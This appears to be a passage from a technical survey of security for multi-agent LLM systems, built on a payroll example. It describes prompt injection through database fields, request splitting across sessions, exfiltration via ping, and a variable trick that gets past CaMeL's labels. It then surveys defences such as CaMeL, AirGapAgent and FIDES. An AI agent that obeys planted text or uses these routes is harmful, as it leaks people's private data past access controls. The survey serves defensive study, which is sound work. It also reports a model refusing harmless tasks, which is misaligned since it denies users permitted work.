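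They used a larger model to generate 28,883 training conversations of one to three questions each. The unsafe conversations follow nine patterns. In a "complement query", for instance, the user asks about everyone and then about everyone outside a protected group, much as the planner does. In "attention redirection", the user inserts unrelated questions between the revealing ones. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B made the right decision on their own 540-conversation benchmark, ShieldSQL.

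| Type of conversation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Complement queries | 52.0% | 96.0% |
| Inference from totals and averages | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Attention redirection | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Safe conversations | 57.3% | 84.3% |
| All | 52.4% | 84.6% |

The trained model recognises simple subtraction well, but a few irrelevant questions still cause errors. It also refuses about one safe conversation in six. Its SQL returned the right result for only 33.9% of ShieldSQL's safe questions, up from 26.9% before training.

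The gains are probably smaller outside this benchmark, because Liu and colleagues used the same method to generate the training conversations and the test. On SecureSQL, an older test where guessing would score about 50%, accuracy rose only from 54.9% to 64.4%.

They argue that their approach is more practical than differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to answers. But in their main comparison they count every noisy answer as wrong, even though an average of 61 thousand instead of 60 thousand might suit a budget planner well.

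Unlike an agent that reads the salaries first, this design decides whether to answer without using query results, so a refusal cannot reveal what Dana earns. However, the model has no access to the number of people a query covers. "Everyone below manager" is harmless in a department with ten managers but dangerous in a department with one. An ordinary program could catch subtraction more reliably than a language model's judgement by counting the members of each group and comparing the group with earlier ones.

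All these defences need a record of what the user has already asked. An agent's long-term memory might provide one, but it can also help the attacker. *FragFuse* (Rao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents protected by guards that check each request against a policy. The guards examine only the current message, while the agent also draws on memories of earlier conversations. A user can therefore split a forbidden request across several sessions so that no single message breaks the policy, and the agent combines the parts after the check.

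Rao and colleagues tested this on four agents that shop, browse the web, operate a computer or use other tools. The forbidden requests were mostly for actions, such as buying alcohol for someone under age, rather than for confidential facts. The attack got past the guards 86.3% of the time on average, and the agent completed the forbidden task in 41.1% of cases overall, compared with 5.7% for the baseline. The attack needed no special access or memory shared between users. Tools that detect prompt injection or unusual text did not stop it effectively.

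A guard that checked the agent's final action instead of the user's message would receive the reassembled request. Database permissions already work this way, so they would block a query for Dana's salary however the planner had split up the request, but they would not block the two averages. To catch those, the company would need to compare each new average with every earlier one it has released about the same people, including those from past sessions and those given to other users.

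## Planted instructions that move data between agents

Someone who can't log in to the payroll system may still be able to get salary data from it. They only need a way to store text where one of the company's agents will read it. The access comes from a privileged user, such as the head of payroll, who asks an ordinary question without knowing the text is there.

### How the attack gets past access control

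Suppose the company has a staff directory that every employee may read and a salary table that only payroll may read. A contractor has no access to the agents but can edit one directory entry. The contractor types an instruction into its department name field. Days later, the head of payroll asks how many people work in each department.

The user-facing agent passes the question to the data agent, which reads the directory, including the contractor's entry. If the data agent treats that entry as an instruction, it also queries the salary table. It then returns the headcounts, the salaries and a request to send the salaries to a certain address. The user-facing agent, which is also the orchestrator, treats this request as the next step of the job and has an email agent send the message. The email discloses Dana's salary of 80 thousand and everyone else's salary outside the company, and the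 head of payroll may see only the headcounts.

Every permission check works correctly, because the head of payroll may both read salaries and send email. The rules about what contractors can read never apply, because the contractor has not requested anything. The data agent resembles a confused deputy, except that the user it works for has the authority it misuses.

Dividing the work between agents offers limited protection. The data agent can't send email, and the email agent can't read the database. In the test system that Naik and colleagues built, neither agent has information that the other exists. But if the data agent includes the request in its answer, the orchestrator, which can call both agents, carries it out.

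A token limited to the directory would block the second query in this example. But if the head of payroll had asked for a summary of this year's pay, the data agent would have needed the salaries anyway, and the only improper step would have been the email.

### What OMNI-LEAK measured

In Naik and colleagues' OMNI-LEAK experiments, the private table held employees' social security numbers, and the planted text was in the public table. They suggest that an outsider could plant such text by filing a customer complaint that the company's software stores automatically.

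Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks. Three present the export as a step that must come before the answer, three as a compliance requirement and three as part of a fixed output format, while the tenth combines these tactics. Each attack has two versions. One includes the exact query that would read the private table, and the other is designed for an attacker who doesn't know how the database is organised. They ran both versions with five harmless user questions and three database sizes, repeating each combination ten times. That makes 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 runs for each of five models.

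Their measure is the expected number of user queries for one successful attack. If *S* of *N* runs succeed, it is

*E* = *N* / *S*, rounded up.

The table shows *E* when the attacker doesn't know the database's structure and the same model runs every agent. Each figure comes from 500 runs.

| Model | 5 rows per table | 20 rows per table | 100 rows per table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7 | 7 | 9 |
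| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 34 | 56 |
| o4-mini | No success | No success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success | No success |

For GPT-4.1-mini, three other tables in the paper give 13 instead of 9. With either figure, the size of the database made no consistent difference. Hiding the database's structure helped only moderately. Attackers who knew the structure needed 17 to 23 queries against GPT-4.1 and succeeded once in 1,500 runs against o4-mini.

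These averages understate what a well-prepared attacker could do, because they include attacks that hardly ever work, such as the three based on a fixed output format, which succeeded once in 450 runs. Against GPT-4.1, the combined attack needed only 10 to 17 queries when the attacker had no knowledge of the database. An attacker who could practise on a similar system would presumably plant the most effective text.

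The attacks also made answers to users' questions less accurate. With 20 rows per table, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of questions correctly without planted text and 64.6% with it. A user might therefore notice that something was wrong, though possibly only after the email was sent.

Naik and colleagues warn against taking comfort in a low success rate. They calculate that in a company of 100 people, one success in 500 queries could mean a leak within five days. If each person asks one question a day, the company reaches 500 questions on the fifth day. Five days is an average, however. If every question carries an independent 1-in-500 chance of a leak, the probability of at least one leak in five days is

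1 − (499/500)^500 ≈ 63%.

It reaches 95% after 15 days. With GPT-4.1-mini, at about one success in seven, the first leak would probably happen on the first day.

The calculation assumes that every question involves the planted text and comes from someone who is allowed to read the private data. If only 5 of the 100 daily questions met both conditions, the average wait would be 100 days. But the attacker needs only one success, because it sends every social security number in the table.

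### A weak data agent behind a strong orchestrator

A company might save money by using its best model as the orchestrator and a cheaper one for routine queries. Naik and colleagues tested this arrangement with Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model in their study, and GPT-4.1-mini, the most vulnerable.

With Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the other agents, attacks needed 6 to 16 queries, depending on the attack version and database size. That is only a little better than using GPT-4.1-mini for every agent. With the roles reversed, attacks never succeeded in four of the six conditions and needed 84 and 250 queries in the other two.

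Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the planted instruction when it reported to the orchestrator. Sonnet 4 often identified the original text as suspicious when reading it firsthand, but the paraphrase contained no direct sign of an attack.

This result comes from one pair of models, so it doesn't prove that the data agent always matters more. But the explanation probably applies more widely. An instruction looks out of place in a field that should contain a department's name, but by the time the request reaches the orchestrator, it appears to be part of another agent's answer. A company that relies on a model to spot planted text should therefore put a strong model where the agents first read that text.

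The number of agents seems to matter less than which models run them. When Naik and colleagues added an agent for writing reports and another for scheduling meetings, GPT-4.1 was about as vulnerable as before, and Gemini 2.5 Flash became harder to attack.

### Leaks without an email

An attacker doesn't need an outgoing message if the agents can write somewhere the attacker can read. Naik and colleagues tested this by removing the email agent and changing the planted text to an instruction to put the private numbers in the public table.

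Claude Sonnet 4 had resisted every attack that involved email but failed here. With an orchestrator and a data agent, attacks needed 78 to 500 queries when the attacker didn't know the database's structure, and only 9 to 12 when the attacker knew it. The wording was otherwise almost identical. In one log from the email test, Sonnet 4 described the text as a malicious injection and ignored it, but in a log from the copying test, it treated the text as a genuine message that was blocking the task.

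Naik and colleagues suggest that safety training taught Sonnet 4 to recognise phishing attempts with suspicious email addresses, though they did not test this. If they are right, the model learned to spot a familiar kind of scam, which is much less useful than learning never to take instructions from a database field.

A similar attack worked on a commercial product. ServiceNow sells software for managing help-desk tickets and other records, and its Now Assist feature adds AI agents. In November 2025, The Hacker News reported that the security company AppOmni had found a way to make these agents recruit more powerful ones.

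Three default settings made this possible. The available language models supported a feature called agent discovery, which finds another agent when the first can't complete a task alone. The software automatically put agents in the same team if an administrator deployed them to the same chat interface. It also made each newly published agent discoverable by the others in its team.

Aaron Costello of AppOmni created a ServiceNow account that could file tickets but could not read other people's. He filed a ticket with an instruction in its description, then used an administrator's account to have an agent process it. That agent was only meant to categorise and summarise tickets, but the instruction led it to call a second agent that could edit records, and the contents of a confidential ticket ended up in his own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In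 other tests, Costello got an agent to give an attacker's account administrator rights, and sent the contents of records out by email.

As in the payroll example, the agents ran with the permissions of the person who started the task rather than those of the person who wrote the planted instructions. A filter on outgoing email would have missed the first attack, because the confidential text never left ServiceNow.

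ServiceNow confirmed that the software was behaving as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Its position has some merit, since AppOmni agrees that the attack depended entirely on settings customers can change. But the risky settings were the defaults, and AppOmni found that customers often didn't realise their agents were in the same team.

AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but its main recommendations don't require that product. Customers can require a person's approval before an agent edits records or sends email. They can also put agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets from strangers can't call on one that edits records. This separation would limit the effect of planted text, though the first agent could still follow it.

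### What newer models change

All five models in OMNI-LEAK date from 2025, and the best current models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they tended to work on many models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on the first attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. In the tool-use scenarios, which most resemble a data agent's work, the rate was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

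An independent test of newer models found smaller differences between the leading companies' models, and a different ranking. *FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, adds attacks to realistic professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks are based on ones PromptArmor has found in practice. The table shows some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
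|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% ± 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The choice of model matters a great deal, but a newer version isn't always safer, as the two Kimi models show. GPT-5.6 Sol also did poorly here, even though OpenAI had reported a sixfold reduction in its prompt-injection failures. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to find weaknesses and Anthropic has one to report good results, so an ordinary company's results with Claude may fall somewhere between their figures.

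Results also depend on how recent the attacks are. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's later report on Fable 5.1, which included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, put the figure for Opus 5 at 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used tests as already too easy for OpenAI's latest models, which is one reason the company trained a model to find new attacks.

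Attacks that adapt succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, that improves with practice. Anthropic trained a strong version of Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then had it make 200 attempts in each one against Fable 5.1. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. Anthropic's extra safeguard, "probes" that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it, reduced this to 12.80%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

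Every successful attack without probes came through the older Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's system uses in place of Fable 5.1 when a separate safety filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests in this test. The attack failed in all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. As in Naik and colleagues' mixed system, the weaker model determined how safe the whole system was.

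Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real attacks, since most attackers don't know the target system's details and risk detection if they keep trying. This reasoning applies less to a contractor or employee who can see how the payroll agents respond.

These rates also don't give a reliable estimate of the time until a leak. At 100 queries a day, a 0.1% success rate would suggest a leak about every ten days only if each query were an independent attempt, and results for an older model show that attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly against some targets and keep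 failing against others no matter how many are tried.

The same is probably true of a sentence that sits unchanged in a database. A low average rate could mean that most companies never leak anything while a few leak repeatedly, so the payroll company would learn more from testing its own agents on its own tables than from a published average.

Cheap models, which a company might well choose for its data agent, also seem to be getting better at resisting planted instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes this progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work. It could narrow the gap that made GPT-4.1-mini such a poor data agent.

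Checks outside the main model can reduce the risk further. In some products, Anthropic combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. In a test of 110 browser scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without these safeguards and never with them. At the payroll company, a probe could inspect the directory entries before the data agent acts on them, and a classifier could stop an email containing salaries. The probe would need to run at the data agent, because the orchestrator might receive only a paraphrase of the entries.

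Both checks still depend on a model to recognise an attack. Two other approaches depend on this less. Designs such as CaMeL fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, and integrity labels mark text from outsiders as untrusted wherever it goes.

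## Keeping restricted data out of the user-facing agent

CaMeL is one of several designs that rely on the fact that an agent cannot repeat what it never received. If the user-facing agent never has Dana's salary, neither persuasion nor planted text can make the agent reveal it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it, as an operating system does with the programs it runs.

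The principle holds only if the company closes every route to the data. The same paper describes an attack on Claude Code. The agent asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which tests a network connection. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out through ping.

### Choosing the data before the conversation

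*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) presented an early design of this kind for a personal agent that holds its user's details and talks to outsiders, such as a restaurant taking a booking. The paper's attack, context hijacking, is to describe a false situation in which sharing a private fact would be appropriate. In one example, the restaurant claims that aliens will attack the Earth unless the agent reveals the user's age. A useful agent is always open to some version of this attack, because for almost any fact there is a real situation in which the agent should share it. For instance, it has to give medical details to a doctor's office, so an attacker can pretend to be one.

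AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. A "minimiser" reads the user's task and all the user's data, and picks out the fields that the task requires. A second model then talks to the outsider with only those fields. If *t* is the task, *U* the user's data and *q* the outsider's question, an ordinary agent *A* answers with *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*), while AirGapAgent answers with

*A*(*q*, *t*, *M*(*t*, *U*)).

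The minimiser *M* runs without *q*, so nothing the outsider writes can influence its choice. The table shows the share of private fields that stayed private in a test with invented user profiles.

| Model | Ordinary agent, plain question | Ordinary agent, hijacking | AirGapAgent, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
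| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

These models are long out of date, and current ones would probably dismiss the claim about aliens. But the protection doesn't depend on that, because the second model can't reveal a field it doesn't have, even if it is deceived. The protection also lowered Gemini Ultra's accuracy on appropriate plain questions, from 98.9% as an ordinary agent to 88.7% as an AirGapAgent.

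The minimiser can still select the wrong fields. When Bagdasarian and colleagues described the task only by its general area, such as "healthcare", average protection against plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The fields it releases can also reveal ones it withholds. An email address often contains a name, and Dana's job grade could reveal Dana's salary.

Legitimate requests that nobody foresaw are harder to handle. A doctor's office might need to know about a patient's exercise habits, which the minimiser left out because the task didn't mention them. AirGapAgent then asks the user whether to release that field. Each test was a single question and answer, so the results don't show how often such requests would arise or how carefully users would decide.

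The payroll company also has a different adversary, the planner. AirGapAgent trusts the user, who describes the task, and distrusts the outsider. Here the planner describes the task, and could hijack the minimiser by calling the task "an audit of Dana's pay". The minimiser would have to work from the planner's recorded role instead of that description, and requests for more data should go to a payroll officer.

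### Planning without reading

A minimiser decides which data an agent may read, but an agent can also handle data without reading it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models to defend against prompt injection. A privileged model takes the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes values between them.

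If the user asks for a summary of an email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. The quarantined model summarises VAR1, and the controller stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to display VAR2, without having seen the text of the email or the summary.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also had a gap, described in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

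CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, closes this gap by checking where values go. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, which an interpreter runs. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these tags against a policy before each tool call. In Bob's case, the policy can require the user's approval for any address that isn't already trusted.

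The planner's question would go through such a system as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the question and a description of the available tools. It writes a program that gets the department's average from the database, stores it as "average" and displays it.
2. The interpreter runs the query through the view that returns only averages, and tags the value as one the planner may read.
3. The interpreter checks the tag and displays 60 thousand. The privileged model never receives the number.

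If the program fetched Dana's row instead, the tag would allow only payroll staff to read it, so the interpreter would not display it. The interpreter would also block an average the program calculated from all five salaries, unless a declassification rule released it.

The company would have to add the check on what appears on the screen, since CaMeL mainly protects an honest user from other people. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the user's initial prompt among the system's gaps. But the design does limit what an AI provider receives. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company could then use an outside provider's best model for planning without sending that provider any salary data.

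### CaMeL with several agents

The contractor's planted directory entry could not change a CaMeL agent's plan, but this protection can fail when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator, an SQL agent and a notification agent in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, each running CaMeL separately. They asked the system to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

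The SQL agent and the orchestrator handled the planted text as a variable, so their plans didn't change. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treats such messages as user instructions. The notification agent sent the Slack message and the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another.

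The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, such as "Send the attached text to the recipient", and named values that the receiving agent's privileged model can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. For the best models, the argument for using CaMeL therefore depends more on attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

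The table shows how many harmless tasks the same systems completed, first in industrial maintenance and then in office work, banking and travel.

| Model | Industrial, no CaMeL | Industrial, multi-CaMeL | Office, no CaMeL | Office, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
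| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

Stronger models generally lost less performance. Fable 5 refused some harmless office tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test, and this partly explains its low office scores. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Some programs also failed to detect substituted data. When one agent had no data for the requested period, it returned data for a nearby period, and the program used it. The payroll planner could receive last year's average in the same way.

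These figures leave out much of CaMeL's effect on legitimate work, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any policy on who may receive what, which is the part the payroll company needs most. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on banking tasks with its policy checks on. It blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 harmless runs, about half as many as without the checks. A policy written for one narrow job, such as reporting averages, would probably block fewer legitimate requests than a general one.

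Garby and colleagues also found a task that defeats the separation between planning and reading. When told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could use any of its tools to carry out any instruction in the file. Instructions planted in the file worked when the policy checks were off.

### Planning from the schema alone

A database agent often doesn't need a second model, because a query language separates the plan from the data. The agent reads only the schema, which lists the tables, their columns and each column's data type. It then writes a query, and ordinary software sends the result straight to the user. The SQL agent in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* can also write code to analyse the result or draw a chart without seeing any rows.

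The user still sees whatever the query returns, as with any result sent straight to the screen. One of the paper's sample requests is "Show the distribution of salaries in department C". For Dana's department, the chart would have five points, including one at 80 thousand, and anyone who knows that Dana is the most senior could work out Dana's pay. The paper acknowledges that isolating the code from other systems doesn't stop leakage through the analysis or the charts.

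The query therefore has to run under the planner's identity. Under a shared account, the chart would appear even if the planner weren't allowed to see the data. That would be less safe than having a model read the result, because the model might detect the problem and withhold the chart.

An agent that can't read rows also writes worse queries. *RAISE* (2025) describes a database agent that explores the data before writing a query, for example checking whether a column's values follow a consistent format or whether one table lacks records that another has. Suppose the salary table lists some of Dana's colleagues under "Finance" and others under "Fin." An agent that reads only the schema may search for "Finance" and leave the others out of the department's average. The company can reduce such errors by giving the agent a list of the department names in use, which isn't restricted.

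### Cutting messages down to fixed fields

If the data agent has to read the rows, a filter can still limit what it passes on. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) describes "firewall" designs that make outgoing user data less specific and force incoming messages into a structure suited to the task. For agents that use the Model Context Protocol, it proposes building these controls on interceptors, which can inspect, change or block traffic between an agent and its tools.

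The data agent could answer the planner's question with three fields: the department, the average and a success-or-failure code. Ordinary software would delete anything else before the reply reached the orchestrator, including a helpful remark that one person earns far more than the rest or a planted request to email the salaries.

*Design Patterns* gives an even stricter example, in which a separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is misclassified. Willison makes the same exception to the dual-model rule, letting the quarantined model pass a category to the privileged model if software first confirms that the category is on a fixed list.

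This filter checks the form of a reply but not its meaning. A data agent that obeys planted text or makes a mistake could put Dana's 80 in the field for the average, and the filter would accept it because it is a number. The company can avoid this by having the database calculate the average and fill in the field. A field for free-text comments would remove most of the protection.

Someone also has to choose the fields in advance. Kochar and colleagues consider this hard for agents in general, because a request in ordinary language doesn't specify which data it requires. Choosing fields is much easier for a payroll report that planners request every month than for an assistant that may receive any question.

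### Routes that remain

Even when a reply contains no restricted value, other signals can reveal one, the most obvious being error messages. The SQL agent in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) rewrites and retries its query after an error, as many such agents do. The agent in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) returns either the data or the error to the user.

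Database error messages often quote the value that caused the error, so a query that tries to convert Dana's salary into a date might produce a message containing "80000". Replacing the message with "query failed" helps, but the failure can still reveal information. For example, a query that divides by the difference between Dana's salary and 80,000 fails only if Dana earns exactly 80,000. If the database denies the planner access to the salary column, it rejects both queries before reading any salary.

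The number of rows a query returns can also leak restricted data. A data agent might report "1 row returned" to show the user-facing agent that the query worked. If the query asked for everyone in the department who earns more than 75 thousand, that message reveals that one person does. The planner could then estimate that person's salary by raising the threshold until the count falls to zero. It is safer for the data agent to report only that the query ran, whether or not it found any rows.

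A program can also reveal a restricted value through what it does next. CaMeL blocks the simplest version, in which a program sends an email only if Dana earns more than 75 thousand, because the decision to send depends on a secret. Garby and colleagues found a way around this, based on an example from the 1970s. Applied to Dana, the program would work like this:

1. Set two variables, A and B, to "yes".
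2. If Dana earns more than 75 thousand, change A to "no".
3. If A is still "yes", change B to "no".
4. If B is still "yes", send the email.

Dana earns 80 thousand, so A becomes "no", and CaMeL marks A as secret. The program then skips the change to B. CaMeL marks a variable only when the program changes it, so B stays unmarked and the email goes out. If Dana earned 70 thousand, B would become "no" and the email wouldn't go out. An attacker would struggle to get such a program written by planting text, because the privileged model doesn't read that text, but a prying user could ask for one.

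Garby and colleagues found another leak in the software around CaMeL, which retries a program after it fails. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one yes-or-no fact about it, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret. Multi-CaMeL avoids this because it doesn't retry. But it still lets data determine which of several planned steps runs, and someone who can see which step runs may learn about the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that a program's running time can leak information even when the controls on data are strong.

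### Tasks that need the data

The designs in this group work best when someone can specify the steps before seeing the data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compares 41 defences and finds that most can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. Such tasks are common and include following a configuration file and fixing software.

Planning in advance can also take more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that in a test on 17 computer-use tasks, CaMeL increased the text the models read by about two-thirds and the text they wrote about 35-fold. The runs with CaMeL allowed up to five attempts per task, which probably accounts for some of the increase. A program that fetches one average would be far shorter than the programs for these tasks.

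For the planner, it is mostly an advantage that the agent can't read salaries. If the planner asks why the average is so high, an agent that has only the average, 60 thousand, can't expose Dana by explaining it. The restriction matters more when the data is wrong. If someone had typed Dana's salary as 800 thousand instead of 80 thousand, the average would be 204 thousand. The agent could warn that this looks too high, but it couldn't find the cause.

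The company could let the data agent look for the cause and report back, but an answer such as "one salary is ten times too high" again reveals something about one person to the planner. It would be safer to send the question to a payroll officer, whose own agent can read the rows because the officer is allowed to see them.

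## Labels that follow the data

The payroll officer's agent can read every salary and can also write to people who aren't allowed to see them. A permission check applies when the agent reads the rows. Information-flow control also covers what the agent does with the data afterwards. It attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label through every computation and checks it before releasing anything. CaMeL's tags are labels of this kind.

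### Two labels and two rules

The standard model goes back to Dorothy Denning, who in 1976 arranged security labels in a lattice. This is an ordered set in which any two labels have a join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. The payroll company can manage with two labels, public and payroll, of which payroll is the stricter. With ⊔ for the join,

public ⊔ public = public, and public ⊔ payroll = payroll.

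A value computed from several inputs takes the join of their labels, and it may go only to a recipient cleared for that label. If *y* is computed from *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and ⊑ means "no stricter than", then

label(*y*) = label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*xₙ*), and *y* may go to *r* only if label(*y*) ⊑ clearance(*r*).

The department's headcount is labeled public, so the budget planner may have it. Dana's salary is labeled payroll, and so is any sentence that mentions it, even if the text around it is public. The average of 60 thousand is also labeled payroll because it comes from five payroll values. The planner has only public clearance, so under these rules it cannot receive the average, which is the one number the company wants it to have.

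A label can also be a list of permitted readers. Joining two such labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If the payroll officer and the finance director may read the salaries, and the finance director and the head of human resources may read the performance reviews, then only the finance director may read a summary of both.

A second pair of labels, trusted and untrusted, records whether an outsider could have written the data. Untrusted is the stricter label here, so anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. The contractor's entry in the staff directory is untrusted, as is whatever an agent writes after reading it. A company can then forbid an agent from sending email unless the decision to send it is trusted.

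### FIDES on the payroll question

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to a language-model agent. Its system, FIDES, is a program that runs around the model and decides, after each new message, whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. FIDES keeps the conversation so far, one label for the whole conversation (the context's label), and a store of hidden values.

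Suppose the company runs its data agent under FIDES and gives the user-facing agent public clearance, because whatever that agent receives may reach the planner. The question about the average then goes as follows:

1. The question arrives with the label public. FIDES adds it to the conversation, sets the context's label to public ⊔ public = public, and queries the model.
2. The model asks for a tool that reads the department's salary rows. Whatever the model writes takes the context's label, so this request is public. Ordinary code checks the call against the company's policy and runs it.
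3. The tool returns five public names and five payroll salaries. FIDES compares each field's label with the context's. It shows the model the names, but it stores the salaries and shows only placeholders, such as PAY1. The context stays public.
4. The model calls an averaging tool and passes it the five placeholders. FIDES puts in the real salaries, with their labels. The tool has payroll clearance, so the call goes ahead. The result, 60, takes the join of its inputs' labels, which is payroll, so FIDES hides it as AVG.
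5. The model asks to send AVG to the user-facing agent. FIDES looks up the value, finds the label payroll and refuses the call.

The model has set up the whole calculation without reading a salary. Costa and colleagues compare this design with a simpler labelled agent, in which the rows would enter the conversation at step 3. The context's label would then become public ⊔ payroll = payroll, and the agent could no longer send the planner even the headcount.

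Sometimes the model can't continue without the contents of a placeholder. It can have FIDES reveal the value, which raises the context's label, or it can query a second model that has no tools. The second model's answer goes into a new hidden variable and inherits the labels of everything in that model's input.

By default, FIDES checks the agent's tool calls but not its final reply, because Costa and colleagues trust the user and worry about outsiders who plant text. They note that the check can also cover replies. The company would have to include replies, because otherwise the data agent could state a salary in its last message.

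### What the labels guarantee

FIDES is designed to provide a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d* and *d*′ be two versions of the company's data that agree on everything public, and let *g* be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires that *g*(*d*) and *g*(*d*′) also agree on everything public. If Dana had earned 85 thousand instead of 80 and the agent had taken the same steps, someone with only public clearance would see no difference.

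This claim applies only when the agent takes the same steps, so it is weaker than noninterference, which also covers cases where different data leads the agent to act differently. Costa and colleagues support the claim with formal definitions and a lemma about how steps combine, but they don't give a full theorem about FIDES. They assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input and that timing and message size reveal nothing. The labels must also be correct. If someone copies the salaries into an unlabelled spreadsheet, FIDES will treat the copy as public.

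Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o followed planted instructions 152 times. With policy checks on, neither that agent nor FIDES followed any, though the benchmark's scoring counted a few attacks as successful, which Costa and colleagues examined and discounted. The labels therefore stopped these attacks whether or not the agent hid values in variables. Hiding values mainly affected how much work the agent could still do, measured by the share of tasks it completed when there was no attack.

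| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

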